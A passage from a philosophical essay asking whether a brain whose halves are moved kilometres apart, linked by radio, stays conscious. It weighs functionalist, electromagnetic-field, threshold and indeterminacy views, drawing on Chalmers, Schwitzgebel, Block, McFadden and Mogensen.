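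Chalmers also argues that if experience depended on details that make no functional difference, it might change all the time without our knowing. The molecules in a brain are constantly changing, and he lists position among the properties of a part that can change while its function stays the same. A living brain does move slightly with every heartbeat. We assume that this doesn't change our experience because we think we would notice, but someone who says that the woman could miss a large change can no longer rely on that reason. They can still say that a shift of a fraction of a millimetre is too small to have much effect, while a shift of kilometres could have a large one. But they would be guessing, since on their view no one could tell from the inside.

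The two arguments show that anyone who thinks experience fades with distance must allow that sane, attentive people could be wrong about what they are feeling right now. I think this is a real problem for that view, but someone who already distrusts introspection may not mind it. So the arguments don't prove that distance is irrelevant.

Applying the argument to distance also requires the same assumptions as the separation argument: the links carry every influence that matters, signals arrive on time, and the compact system was conscious or at least supported someone who was. A scattered computer that runs a thousand times slower can't trade circuits with one at normal speed, so Chalmers admits that the dancing argument can't rule out that speed affects consciousness. We can still use it to compare compact and scattered circuits within a system that is already slow.

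### Squids with detachable limbs

Another defence of the first answer starts with naturally scattered creatures. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, a draft of a paper published in 2015, Schwitzgebel (2012) argues that people are deeply prejudiced against visibly discontinuous things. He calls this prejudice "contiguism", by analogy with racism and speciesism, and suspects it may even be built into our visual system.

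He imagines the Sirian supersquid, an ocean animal with a thousand tentacles that contain most of its brain. Its nerves carry light. Its ancestors evolved tentacles that can detach and keep exchanging light signals with the rest of the animal through the water, which helps with hunting and reaching into narrow places. A supersquid can therefore send its limbs far across the sea while it goes on thinking a single train of thought. Its limbs may mingle with those of other supersquids, but each animal uses its own pattern of wavelengths, so their thoughts don't mix. Supersquids are as intelligent as humans, and some write books about consciousness.

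Schwitzgebel thinks a neutral observer who visited both planets would have no good reason to count humans as conscious and supersquids as unconscious. His argument is about fairness between the two species. It doesn't show that writing books proves a supersquid is conscious, and a doubter can reply that a system without experience might produce the same books. But the doubter doesn't usually say this about a foreigner or an octopus, and would have to explain why gaps between the parts should make the difference. It would be a poor explanation to say that humans are in one piece, since a supersquid philosopher could just as well doubt the consciousness of animals whose limbs don't come off.

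The supersquid example also lacks some of the features that make the divided brain disturbing. Nobody cuts the animal up, and being scattered is a normal part of its day. If a supersquid seems more plausibly conscious than a brain in 86 billion containers, some of our resistance to the scattered brain must come from the surgery, the containers or the number of pieces, because the supersquid's parts can be just as far apart.

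Schwitzgebel's other aliens, the Antarean antheads, look like woolly mammoths. Their heads and humps contain ten million insects in place of neurons, and they think about ten times more slowly than we do. The antheads love Shakespeare, though no single insect knows anything about him. Sometimes the insects leave through the mouth, spread out and come back, and the anthead can later report what it was thinking while they were out. Schwitzgebel says that a materialist who accepts that such creatures are conscious has given up the requirements that a conscious being be spatially continuous and that its parts be mindless cells.

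Schwitzgebel then turns to the United States. It is spread over a continent, its people exchange enormous amounts of information, and it pursues goals and issues statements about its own condition. He argues that if a materialist's standard for consciousness is loose enough to include rabbits and odd aliens, the United States probably meets it. He agrees that this sounds bizarre, but he doesn't trust common sense on such questions.

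Someone can accept that distance makes no difference without going as far as he does. The woman's scattered brain has the organisation of a human brain, which is our best example of a conscious system. The United States is organised differently, and bringing all its citizens together in one field would not settle whether its organisation is the right sort for consciousness.

### The gaps in an ordinary brain

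The demand for continuity is also hard to state in a way that a normal brain satisfies. James Blackmon begins *Minds and Material Composition* by observing that physics already describes the human brain as a scattered object. Like anything made of molecules, the brain consists of particles with space between them.

Most neurons that communicate don't touch either. At a typical synapse, a chemical messenger crosses a gap of about 20 nanometres. So if a conscious thing can't have gaps between its parts, nobody is conscious. A more careful requirement would be that the parts must be bound together. Blackmon's observation doesn't count against this requirement, because the atoms of a brain are bound to one another and radio-linked neurons are not. But it's hard to see why an experience such as smelling a rose would depend on the parts being bound together.

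### The nation of China

The best-known objection to functionalism, from Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), involves a mind spread across a country. Block starts with a body whose head is full of little men. They carry out a machine table, which lists the next state and the output for each combination of state and input. Each man handles one line of the table. Together they give the body the same functional organisation as a person, as described by the version of functionalism Block was attacking.

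Block then offers a variant, printed as *The China Brain*, which he thinks is more likely to be compatible with the laws of nature. The government of China gives each of its billion citizens a two-way radio that connects them to one another and to an artificial body, and for an hour they realise a human mind. Block finds it absurd that the nation would then have experiences of its own. According to the lecture notes *Functionalism and qualia*, he uses the term "liberalism" for functionalism's fault of attributing minds to things that have none.

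In many later versions of the story, each citizen acts as a neuron, which makes the nation easier to compare with the scattered brain. The nation then differs from a normal brain in two ways, in that its parts are spread out and that they are people.

| | Parts close together | Parts far apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parts are neurons | A normal brain | Neurons linked by radio |
| Parts are people | Little men in a head | The nation of China |

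Block offers the little men in a head as a counterexample too, and they are close together. He moved to China because a billion radios are more feasible than a billion tiny men, and the extra distance was a side effect. If the head full of men already seems mindless, the spread of China can't be what makes the nation seem mindless. We could also leave the distance alone and change the parts, by putting a neuron in a dish wherever there was a citizen with a radio. Some people will find that system easier to accept, and their doubts were about the citizens. Others, such as Unger, will still find it incredible. Their reaction is evidence about distance, if any reaction is, but they had it before anyone mentioned China. (Barnett explains the intuition about China in a third way, which the fourth answer takes up.)

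The nation would also be slow, and again distance has little to do with it. A radio signal crosses 5,000 kilometres in about 17 thousandths of a second, but a person needs at least a fifth of a second to hear it and press a button, so moving everyone into one hall would hardly speed the nation up. A neuron can respond in a few thousandths of a second. The nation might therefore run a hundred times slower than a brain, and would get through only about half a minute of mental life in Block's hour.

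Chalmers replies that it is just as surprising that a hundred billion neurons should produce consciousness, and yet they do, so surprise is a poor guide. An online essay, *China brain*, counters that the strangest claims in physics were accepted because of strong evidence, and that functionalism has nothing comparable. But the essay leaves out the fading qualia argument, which is meant to give an independent reason to accept functionalism. Chalmers applies it to this case by imagining neurons replaced one at a time with homunculi, who can be normal-sized and outside the body if they have radios. If the finished network has no experience, then either experience stops all at once during the replacement or somebody like Joe appears along the way.

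Another reply is to narrow functionalism so that it excludes the nation. *China brain* recommends the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's approach, which ties the roles of mental states to the particular brain mechanisms that carry them out. Citizens with radios may not be the right kind of mechanism. The scattered neurons are better candidates, since they are the same cells working in the same way with longer connections. So a functionalist could use Piccinini's restriction to deny that the nation is conscious and still hold that distance makes no difference, if a radio link counts as part of the right kind of mechanism.

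One could also forbid conscious beings from having conscious beings as parts. Hilary Putnam stipulated in 1965 that nothing which feels pain can be made of parts that feel pain separately, because he wanted to exclude swarms of bees. Block, as Schwitzgebel recounts, found an awkward consequence. If minute conscious creatures got into your brain and each took over the work of one neuron, you would lose consciousness under Putnam's rule, though you would go on talking as before. In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015), Kammerer defends a subtler rule, under which it matters how the members are related to the group as a whole. Schwitzgebel answers in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that this makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members' heads, and that the rule looks ad hoc. Rules of this kind don't prevent a scattered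 brain from being conscious, because single neurons presumably aren't conscious, however far apart they are.

### How far the view goes

If distance makes no difference, then no distance is too great, so long as the signals arrive and keep their timing relative to one another. The speed of light sets a fairly low limit on how far apart a brain's parts can be, but almost no limit for a computer whose parts can wait for signals. A functionalist who thinks that the compact computer was conscious, and that speed doesn't matter, has to say that it is still conscious when its parts orbit different stars and experiencing a single smell takes thousands of years.

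What lay between the parts would also make no difference. Engineers could scatter two such computers through the same region, so that each part's nearest neighbours all belonged to the other computer. One computer could be smelling a rose while the other had a headache. A functionalist would tell them apart as the supersquids do, by checking which parts respond to which signals.

Parts can still be too far apart to form one system. Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, a signal sent today will never reach a galaxy more than about 17 billion light years away. A part there would no longer belong to the system. On this view, this is because signals can no longer reach it, and cutting the wire to a part in the same room would remove that part just as completely.

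## Second answer: consciousness stops at some degree of separation

On the threshold view, a scattered system can stop being conscious even though every signal still arrives on time. Suppose the threshold for the two halves of the woman's brain is four kilometres. Then somebody smells the rose when the halves are exactly four kilometres apart, and nobody does when they are a millimetre further apart. The tolerance premise fails only at that step.

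Support for this view comes from two groups who mostly write about other questions. Some scientists think that consciousness depends on a physical field, which the radio links would not preserve. Some philosophers think that consciousness is either present or absent, with nothing in between, so it could only end at an exact point. The threshold view needs both the scientists' reason to think that distance matters and the philosophers' reason to think that any boundary is sharp.

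### The brain's electromagnetic field

A neuron moves electric charge when it fires, and moving charge creates an electromagnetic field. The fields of neighbouring neurons overlap and add together, giving the brain a complicated, constantly changing field. An EEG records part of this field through electrodes on the scalp. McFadden (2020), in *Integrating information in the brain’s EM field*, argues that consciousness is information in this field.

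His reason is that experience is unified. When the woman looks at the rose and smells it, she has a single experience of both its colour and its scent. Neurons combine information by passing signals, which takes time. *Carving Nature at Its Joints*, a comparison of McFadden's theory with two rivals, gives the example of a computer that forecasts rain. Its final output depends on all the weather data, but the circuits that produce it act at different times, so no physical object ever contains all the information at once. A field combines the effects of its sources without such a calculation, as when a compass needle responds to the magnetism of the whole Earth.

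A functionalist can reply that a unified experience doesn't need a unified physical object, any more than an experience of red needs something red in the head.

*Fields or firings?* points to experiments in which researchers changed people's consciousness by applying electric and magnetic fields to their brains. If the brain's own field were a by-product with no effects, interfering with it should make no difference to consciousness. But the same devices also change which neurons fire, so someone who thinks that only the firing matters would expect these results too.

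The radio links do not carry the brain's field. The messages between devices are electromagnetic waves, but their form depends on the engineers' code. On McFadden's theory, the shape of the brain's field matters, and that shape depends partly on where the neurons are. *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits* gives the example of two neurons that fire at the same rate, one in response to red and the other to middle C. They contribute different information because they are in different places.

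McFadden thinks the field also makes some neurons more or less likely to fire. If he is right, each half would lose the other's slight influence as they moved apart, and a neuron that was about to fire might not. The signals would then differ, so the case would not be a fair test of distance. The surgeons could correct this with tiny electrodes that replaced the missing influence on each neuron. Every neuron would then fire as before, although the halves no longer shared a field of any significant strength. A functionalist would expect the woman to go on smelling the rose, while a follower of McFadden would expect her whole-brain experience to have ended.

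Someone might still smell something, because each half would have its own field. The theory seems to predict two smaller experiences instead of one. The surgeons would have to divide the brain much further to leave no piece with a field complex enough for anything like human experience.

Distance also may not be what ends the shared field. According to *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, a review of many theories, part of McFadden's theory is that the fluid around the brain conducts electricity well enough to shield the brain from outside fields. If so, a similar fluid in the nutrient baths would shield the halves from each other even with the baths side by side. The shared field would disappear when the surgeons put the halves in separate baths, before they moved either half across town.

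### Brain waves

*Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (Godfrey-Smith, 2023) makes a more cautious case that signals between neurons are not enough for consciousness, without claiming that a field is conscious. Godfrey-Smith thinks nervous systems combine two kinds of activity: targeted signals from cell to cell, and large-scale patterns such as brain waves, which come partly from movements of charged atoms that are too weak to make a neuron fire. He conjectures that this combination is central to the biology of experience.

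Some of his evidence comes from flies. Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies two objects that flickered at different rates. The flies usually attended to the larger object, and their brain activity matched its flicker. The researchers then stimulated a reward circuit in the flies' brains to make the smaller object more attractive. The flies attended to it more, and a faster brain wave synchronized with its flicker. So these waves seem to play a part in attention, even in an animal with about 200,000 neurons. In humans, attention is closely related to experience, though the two aren't the same.

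Godfrey-Smith also thinks brain waves could explain why an experience feels like a whole, with something in focus, other things in the background and an overall mood. Many influences can alter a large-scale pattern at once, so what an animal sees, touches and needs could all affect a single state. He reports Ned Block's objection that if these rhythms matter so much, it is unclear why flickering electric lights don't have obvious effects on our experience. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and leaves it open.

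Godfrey-Smith is arguing against the idea that a computer could be conscious just by running the right program, so his argument needs some adjustment before it applies to distance. Brain waves would survive in the divided brain to the extent that they depend on neurons keeping time through their connections, because the radio links preserve the timing. To the extent that they depend on electrical influences that spread through the tissue, they would weaken unless the surgeons added devices to reproduce those influences. So Godfrey-Smith gives us a reason to doubt that carrying impulses is enough, but no reason to think distance would matter if the links carried everything.

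He also doubts that an artificial part could do exactly what a neuron does. Tiny differences in timing would build up as the replacements continued, and experience might change with them. This is less of a problem when the surgeons are only moving the halves apart, because they fitted the links before they started and each extra centimetre requires only a tiny adjustment to the timing.

Godfrey-Smith is no ally of the threshold view, however. He thinks a sharp line between conscious and non-conscious systems is unlikely.

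### How the field weakens

A simple model of a small electrical source in the brain is a dipole, which consists of a positive charge and an equal negative charge a short distance apart. The field of a single charge falls with the square of the distance. A dipole's two charges partly cancel each other out, and they do so more completely from further away, so its field falls with the cube of the distance. On the line through both charges, at a distance *r* much greater than the gap *s* between them, the strength of the field is approximately

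E = 2kqs / r³

where *q* is the size of each charge and *k* is a constant. Doubling *r* therefore leaves an eighth of the field.

| Distance from the source | Strength of the field, compared with 10 cm |
| --- | --- |
| 10 cm | 1 |
| 20 cm | 1/8 |
| 40 cm | 1/64 |
| 1 m | 1/1,000 |
| 10 km | one part in a million billion |

These figures are idealised, because a real brain contains an enormous number of dipoles that point in different directions and are surrounded by conducting tissue. But they show how quickly the field from one half would weaken at the other as the two moved apart. If a shared field matters to consciousness, most of the effect of separating the halves comes in the first metre, and moving them across town adds very little.

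The field weakens quickly but smoothly with distance. One more millimetre of separation weakens it by about three per cent at 10 centimetres and by about one part in three million at 10 kilometres. Smaller steps would make smaller differences, and the curve has no special point where consciousness might stop.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *Don't forget the boundary problem!*, note that electromagnetic fields weaken rapidly but extend forever. So if an experience simply weakened with the field, moving the halves apart would make the experience fainter but never end it.

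Some field theorists say that beyond a few centimetres, the activity of neurons that aren't firing in step is indistinguishable from background noise. Consciousness might end at the distance where the other half's field can no longer be detected above that noise. But the field also weakens smoothly relative to the noise, and the faintest signal an instrument can detect depends on how long it collects data. A field theorist who wants an exact threshold needs some feature that doesn't come in degrees.

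### Boundaries in a field

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy look for such a feature because they want to explain why each person's experience has limits. If a field unites everything within it, they ask, why does the union stop at one person's experience when fields extend beyond the skull? They call this the boundary problem and propose to solve it with topology, the branch of mathematics that studies what stays the same when a shape stretches or bends without tearing. A ring, for example, keeps its one hole however much we stretch it. An object can't have a fraction of a hole, so if a shape changes smoothly, its topology either stays the same or changes all at once.

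A map of two hills illustrates how this could produce an exact distance. A contour line low on the hills goes around both, while a higher one forms a separate loop around each. If the hills slid apart, the ground between them would sink, and at some exact distance a given contour would split from one loop into two.

The same thing happens around two equal positive charges, with electric potential in place of height. When the charges are a distance *d* apart, the potential halfway between them is 4*kq*/*d*. So as they move smoothly apart, the surface where the potential has some chosen value *V* encloses both charges until *d* reaches exactly 4*kq*/*V*, and then splits in two.

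However, this distance depends on the choice of *V*. Halving *V* doubles the distance at which the surface splits, and nothing in the physics makes one value more important than another. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy need a boundary that doesn't depend on anyone's choice. They raise a similar problem for theories that separate minds by areas of weak connection, since how weak the connection has to be seems arbitrary.

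Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that some field lines form closed pockets, which briefly trap energy and information of a certain kind. Physicists have created knotted beams of light with closed field lines. In the brain, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy imagine a pocket perhaps several centimetres wide that lasts for a few milliseconds before another replaces it. Each pocket would have its own point of view, and memory would make a series of them feel like one continuing life.

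If they are right, the woman's experience of the rose might end when the halves of her brain were too far apart for one pocket to enclose both. That distance would probably vary, since each pocket would have its own shape. Near the threshold, a whole-brain pocket might form at one moment and not at the next, though the boundary would be exact at each moment. If the important pockets were only a millimetre wide, moving the halves apart might not break any of them.

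A topological boundary has a clear advantage over a threshold in kilometres, because whether someone is experiencing the smell of a rose shouldn't depend on who is measuring. According to relativity, observers who move relative to each other can disagree about how far apart two things are, but they agree about topological features such as whether a pocket is closed.

But nobody has shown that the brain contains pockets of the right kind. *Digital Computers Will Remain Unconscious Until They Recruit Physical Fields*, a 2022 essay that develops the same idea, admits that there is no leading candidate for the topological feature responsible. When a reader called its definition of a pocket unclear, the author agreed that it needed to be much more precise. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose to model the brain's field, search the model for closed pockets and then try to disrupt them with electromagnetic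 pulses. They predict that consciousness would briefly collapse. Even if it did, the experimenters would have to show that the pulses hadn't caused the collapse by changing how neurons fire.

The 2022 essay also assumes that the whole universe is a field of consciousness, so no experience has to come from nothing. A boundary within the field creates an individual subject. On this view, the woman could cease to exist as a subject at an exact distance, but consciousness would not stop there. Each half might contain a subject of its own.

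### Why there might be no borderline cases

Simon concludes in *Vagueness and Zombies* that it can never be vague whether something is conscious. In Simon's view, a woman who is half asleep may have only dim and muddled experiences, but she is conscious as long as she has any experience at all, just as a dim light is still on.

The comparison with a light makes his conclusion attractive but doesn't prove it. Michael Antony gives an argument in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008). He sets out four conditions for conceiving of a borderline case of anything, and argues that the concept of a conscious state can't meet them all. On Simon's reading, Antony requires a scale that explains why some cases are clear and others borderline, as the number of hairs on a man's head might explain why he is borderline bald. Simon reports an objection that this requirement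 is too strict, because even "bald" might not meet it.

Simon's own argument starts from a different requirement. He thinks every borderline case has some description that would show a competent speaker why it is borderline. For example, a man's height of five foot ten explains why he is borderline tall in a room of ordinary-sized European men.

Simon then turns to philosophical zombies, which are physically just like us but have no experiences. Zombies may be impossible, but he relies on the common view that we can conceive of them without contradiction. If we can, a physical description alone can't rule out that the thing it describes is definitely a zombie, so it can't show that the thing is a borderline case of consciousness.

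Simon himself applies this to distance. One of his examples, for which he cites Zuboff, is a series of brains whose neurons are further and further apart. If we tell a competent speaker that the halves of a brain are five kilometres apart and still in contact, she may not know whether anyone is conscious. But unlike the man's height, this description doesn't show her that the case is borderline.

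Simon thinks descriptions of experience don't help either. A person who listens to quieter and quieter sounds may reach a point where she can't tell whether she heard anything. That might be a borderline case of hearing, but she might equally have stopped hearing at an exact point without knowing where it was.

One problem with Simon's argument is that we may simply not know enough to recognise borderline cases. In 1750, nobody would have thought of a virus as a borderline case of life, but many people do now. Simon takes this possibility seriously. He allows an exception if Russellian monism is true, the view that physics describes only the structure and behaviour of matter, and that consciousness depends on its inner nature. If we understood that inner nature, we might be able to describe borderline cases after all. He also notes that the philosopher David Papineau started from the same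 lack of connection between physical words and words for experience, and concluded that "conscious" is indeterminate. (The third answer takes up the case for borderline consciousness.)

If Simon is right, we can argue for a threshold as follows:

1. At every distance, the divided brain is either definitely conscious or definitely not conscious.
2. It is conscious at the start.
3. It is not conscious when its halves are ten kilometres apart.
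4. Therefore, at some step between these distances, it goes from conscious to not conscious.

Simon's argument supports only the first premise. A functionalist can accept that premise and say that the brain is definitely conscious at every distance. So Simon has shown, at most, that anyone who thinks the brain stops being conscious at some distance must accept a threshold. There could be more than one, because it is logically possible for consciousness to stop at four kilometres, return at five and stop again at six.

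The first premise also conflicts with many theories of what consciousness is. Antony argues in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006) that if our concept of a conscious state is sharp and correct, then common versions of functionalism, dualism and the theory that experiences are brain states are false. These theories tie consciousness to complex physical or functional properties, which usually come in degrees. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy offer the kind of physical theory that someone who agrees with Simon would need, because a closed pocket in a field is either there or not, even though the field's strength comes in degrees.

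### What would set the distance?

Any threshold seems arbitrary. If consciousness ends at four kilometres, why not at three, or at four kilometres and a millimetre? A review of Michael Tye's book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* raises the same objection to other physical features that might explain consciousness, such as brain rhythms and the sharing of information across the brain. These features all come in degrees, so any exact cutoff would be arbitrary.

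One reply is that nature contains many numbers that seem arbitrary. The boiling point of water seems arbitrary until one learns how water molecules attract each other. Other numbers, such as the mass of an electron, have no accepted explanation, but physicists believe in them because they can measure them. No one has explained or measured a distance at which consciousness would end.

A law about separation would have to specify whether it concerned the widest gap between neurons, the average distance between them or something else. If the surgeons sent one neuron to the other side of the world and left the rest of the brain in one bath, the widest gap would be thousands of kilometres, but the average distance would hardly change, and it would be very surprising if the woman lost consciousness. The law would also have to apply to brains of different sizes, and a gap that is tiny compared with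 a whale's brain can be wider than a mouse's whole brain. A theory of pockets might avoid these problems, because the critical distance would follow from the shape of each brain's field, but nobody has worked out such a distance yet.

### One millimetre that ends everything

On the threshold view, moving a part by one millimetre can make the difference between a rich experience and none. Chalmers objects that a law that made experience disappear so suddenly would be unlike any fundamental law we know. Defenders can reply that small changes sometimes have large effects. For example, water that cools slowly stays liquid for a long time and then freezes. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy mention the Sun, where twisted magnetic structures can give way and throw huge clouds of hot gas into space.

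But these changes still pass through intermediate stages, even if quickly. Ice spreads through a bucket of water, and a solar eruption takes time. Such examples might support the view that consciousness fades over a very short distance, but they don't support the claim that there are no intermediate cases.

The splitting surface around two charges is a better example because it is always either one surface or two. But the field barely changes when the surface splits. A defender who relies on topology still has to explain why such a slight physical change should end someone's experience.

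Alternatively, the woman's experience might fade before it ended, just as a light on a dimmer switch can dim smoothly and still go out at an exact point. The last millimetre would then remove only the faintest trace of a smell. But just before that point, the woman would be as wrong about her own experience as Chalmers's Joe, so the defender would avoid the objection to sudden disappearance but face the objection to fading.

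### A boundary nobody could find

The woman could not report crossing the threshold, even after coming back. Suppose the surgeons move the halves of her brain from three kilometres apart to five, past the threshold, and return them a minute later. She is conscious again and seems to remember the whole minute, including the smell of the rose and a joke the neurologist told, though on the threshold view she experienced none of it. Her neurons stored the events of that minute just as they would have at three kilometres, so nothing in her memory distinguishes it from the minutes before and after.

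Epistemicists accept boundaries that nobody can find. One of them, Timothy Williamson, argues that the exact boundary of a word such as "heap" depends on how people use the word, in ways too complicated to trace. If people had used it slightly differently, the boundary would have been a few grains away, but their judgements about particular heaps would have been much the same. So anyone who named the right number of grains would be right by luck. If Williamson is correct, our failure to find a boundary is weak evidence that there isn't one.

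But when a pile of sand stops being a heap, nothing important happens to it. It has lost one grain, and a different description is now correct. On the threshold view, somebody's experience ends at four kilometres, and it would end there however people used the word "conscious". The threshold would be hidden because the woman's neurons do the same things on both sides of it, which is a different reason from Williamson's. His account of heaps makes it easier to believe that an exact boundary could escape detection, but it gives no reason to think that distance can end consciousness. To support that claim, a defender still has to rely on an unproven theory of fields or on the feeling that a brain in two buildings couldn't smell a rose.

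## Third answer: consciousness fades or becomes indeterminate

If distance can end consciousness, there need not be an exact distance at which it ends, just as there is no exact moment when day becomes night. The woman might have less and less experience as the halves of her brain move apart. Or, at some distances, there might be no fact about whether she has any experience.

### Less experience and indeterminate experience

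Suppose the smell of the rose has a strength of 10 while the halves are together, and nobody smells anything once they are ten kilometres apart. If the smell fades steadily, the woman definitely smells the rose at strength 5 when the halves are five kilometres apart. According to the indeterminacy claim, she never smells it more weakly. At five kilometres it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that she smells it at strength 10, and it is definitely false that she smells it at any other strength.

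These claims are easy to confuse because some philosophers also put numbers on indeterminacy. Supervaluationists consider every reasonable place to draw the line for a vague word. They count a statement as true if it is true wherever we draw the line, false if it is false wherever we draw it, and otherwise indeterminate. Some add that a statement is truer the more of these lines make it true. Suppose we could reasonably put the limit of "close enough to be conscious" anywhere from three to seven kilometres. If a computation's parts are *d* kilometres apart, with *d* in that range, they are close enough under a fraction (7 − *d*)/4 of the possible limits.

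| Distance between the halves | Strength of the smell, if it fades | Degree of truth of "she has a smell of strength 10", if it becomes indeterminate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 km | 10 | 1 |
| 4 km | 6 | 0.75 |
| 5 km | 5 | 0.5 |
| 6 km | 4 | 0.25 |
| 10 km | 0 | 0 |

The middle column measures an experience that the woman definitely has, and the right column how close to true it is that she has the original experience.

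It is unclear what "less experience" means. Chalmers describes fading as a change from bright red to tepid pink, but Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, doubts that pink is less of an experience than red. It may just be an experience of a different colour. Likewise, a faint smell might be just as much an experience as a strong one. Fading could instead mean that the woman experiences fewer things, so that she still smells the rose but no longer sees it.

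Her experience might also become less unified. The scent and colour could both stay vivid but no longer belong fully to a single experience. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, take this possibility seriously and also consider a case in which someone has experience A together with B, and B together with C, but not A together with C. Nobody can imagine what that would be like, but they think this is because we try to combine all three in a single act of imagination.

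The quantity of experience could also decrease while its quality stays the same. Bostrom, in *Quantity of Experience* (2006), argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences rather than one, and that a computer with unreliable parts could produce a fractional number of identical experiences. If distance reduced quantity in this way, the smell would be as strong as ever at five kilometres but there would be less of it, much as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two do. The woman would then be right to say that the smell is strong. But Mogensen asks what happens at the end of such a series. If the quality stays the same however small the quantity gets, even the last system is conscious. If the experience keeps its quality until the last step and then disappears, a vivid experience still ends suddenly.

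Any kind of fading raises a similar question. A smell that steadily weakens either never reaches zero or reaches it at some exact distance. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, compares this to money. A person can have a lot of money or a little, but having one penny is still definitely different from having none. So fading makes the last step smaller but no less exact. Someone who thinks the smell fades to nothing can avoid an exact end only by also accepting some indeterminacy, at least about whether the last trace is still there.

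### Unger's conclusion

Unger's reaction to the scattered neurons leads him to think consciousness can be indeterminate. According to Barnett, he thinks neurons can be conscious together only if they aren't too widely scattered, and that because "too widely" is vague, it can be vague whether something is conscious.

This inference is open to doubt because a phrase can sound vague and still have an exact limit. If a shelf breaks at exactly 40 kilograms, "too heavy for this shelf" has an exact limit. Likewise, "too widely scattered to be conscious" would have one if consciousness had no borderline cases. Unger can reply that any exact limit would be arbitrary. But someone who agrees with Simon that consciousness has no borderline cases will conclude either that there is an exact limit anyway or that Unger is wrong about the compact neurons or the scattered ones.

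Unger also has a tentative explanation for his reaction. As the surgeons divide his brain, the neurons contribute less and less to the working of the system and the radio transceivers contribute more, a gradual change that could make consciousness end gradually. But the transceivers contribute more only when the surgeons cut more connections. Once every neuron has its transceivers, moving the containers from one mile apart to two does not change what the neurons and transceivers do. If Unger's explanation is right, consciousness fades while the surgeons are cutting, and moving the pieces further apart does not make it fade more.

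### A sincere report from five kilometres

The main difficulty for the claim that experience fades is the one Chalmers raised about Joe. If the smell of the rose has faded to half its strength at five kilometres, the woman is wrong to say it is as strong as ever, even though nothing in her brain has malfunctioned.

Schwitzgebel's 2024 post offers a way to defend the claim. He writes about chips, but his reasoning also applies to distance. Someone who thinks nobody is conscious at ten kilometres already believes the words "the scent is strong" are false there, or aren't a real report at all. The same words are true when the halves are together. We could start with the compact brain, whose reports we trust, and extend that trust to larger distances, or start with the scattered brain and extend our distrust to smaller ones. Schwitzgebel sees no clear reason to prefer the first. He also repeats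 his earlier point that identical signals would explain the mistake. If a device turned the red light from a red tree into green light before it reached us, we would call the tree green however good our eyesight was.

This makes the woman's error understandable, but the scattered brain at ten kilometres is not quite an example of the same error, because if nobody is conscious there, nobody is mistaken about what they are feeling. At five kilometres a conscious person is mistaken, so Chalmers's objection still applies.

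### Mogensen's reply

Mogensen uses indeterminacy to avoid attributing this kind of error to anyone. He starts with a biological theory on which an experience is a particular kind of activity in nervous tissue, just as water is liquid H₂O and not any clear liquid that people can drink. He then applies this to Chalmers's series, which runs from the man at the basketball game to Robot:

1. The man's vivid experience of the game is a large-scale pattern of brain activity. Any different experience would be a different pattern.
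2. The chips do exactly what the neurons did, so the overall pattern keeps its form. It never turns into the pattern for a dimmer experience.
3. Partway through, it is indeterminate whether activity in a mixture of neurons and chips counts as brain activity.
4. So it is indeterminate whether the man is having the vivid experience, and definite that he isn't having a different one.
5. So it is indeterminate whether he is having any experience.

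Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some stage it is indeterminate whether there is a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, but there is definitely no bronze of anyone else.

On this account, no definitely conscious person is wrong about how vivid his experience is. Early in the series, the man says that the colours are bright, and they are. Late in the series, he is no longer conscious, so he has no experience to be wrong about. In the middle, he may wrongly say that he is definitely conscious, but Mogensen doesn't find this troubling. We believe that people judge their own experience fairly well because we have observed ordinary people, and there are no agreed cases of indeterminate consciousness to learn from.

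It is also not true of any particular step that the man is conscious before it and unconscious after it. A supervaluationist must still accept that there is some such step, because every way of drawing the line puts it somewhere. Epistemicists go further and say that the line really does fall at one particular step. Mogensen adds a second defence for anyone worried by this. If you write "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly, pressing more lightly each time until nothing appears on the page, the writing gets fainter but the socks it describes never get paler. Similarly, whatever carries the man's experience might deteriorate while the game he experiences stays bright, until the carrier fails and the experience ends.

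The main reply depends on two assumptions. The first is that consciousness has vague boundaries. Mogensen thinks it would be unfair to deny this when arguing against a biological theory, since what counts as brain activity is obviously vague. The second is that conscious brain activity is holistic, meaning that the activity behind one part of an experience produces experience only as part of an overall pattern.

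He needs the second assumption because the surgeons might replace all the neurons that handle sight before any others. We might then expect the man to still hear the crowd but see nothing. He would insist that he could see the uniforms, so a definitely conscious person would be badly wrong about his experience. If brain activity is holistic, his hearing can't continue by itself. The whole experience occurs, none of it does, or it is indeterminate whether it occurs.

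This seems to conflict with the fact that people blinded by damage to the visual part of the brain can still hear. Mogensen answers that the overall pattern in their brains contains no visual information. The pattern in the man's head still contains that information because the chips supply it.

Mogensen argues for holism on the grounds that it explains why a person's experiences at any moment belong together, and he notes that Chalmers accepts a form of it. But the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's theory counts against holism, since it implies that activity within a small region at the back of the brain can produce visual experience by itself. Mogensen counters that if Lamme is right, people may have experiences that they can't report, which would also undermine Chalmers's trust in their reports. Still, in a 2024 version of the paper, Mogensen called the need for holism the greatest weakness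 of his reply.

### Moving neurons instead of replacing them

In Mogensen's series, it becomes indeterminate whether the working parts are made of the right material. In the distance series, every neuron remains a neuron, so something else would have to become indeterminate.

His 2024 version distinguishes two senses of "brain activity". In the loose sense, brain activity is any activity in tissue made of neurons and their supporting cells. The woman's neurons have this however far apart they are. In the stricter sense, the tissue must also be organised to play a particular role in an animal's nervous system. The radio links seem to preserve this role too, since her neurons still receive signals from her nose and control her tongue. So in either sense, the theory seems to imply that she remains definitely conscious.

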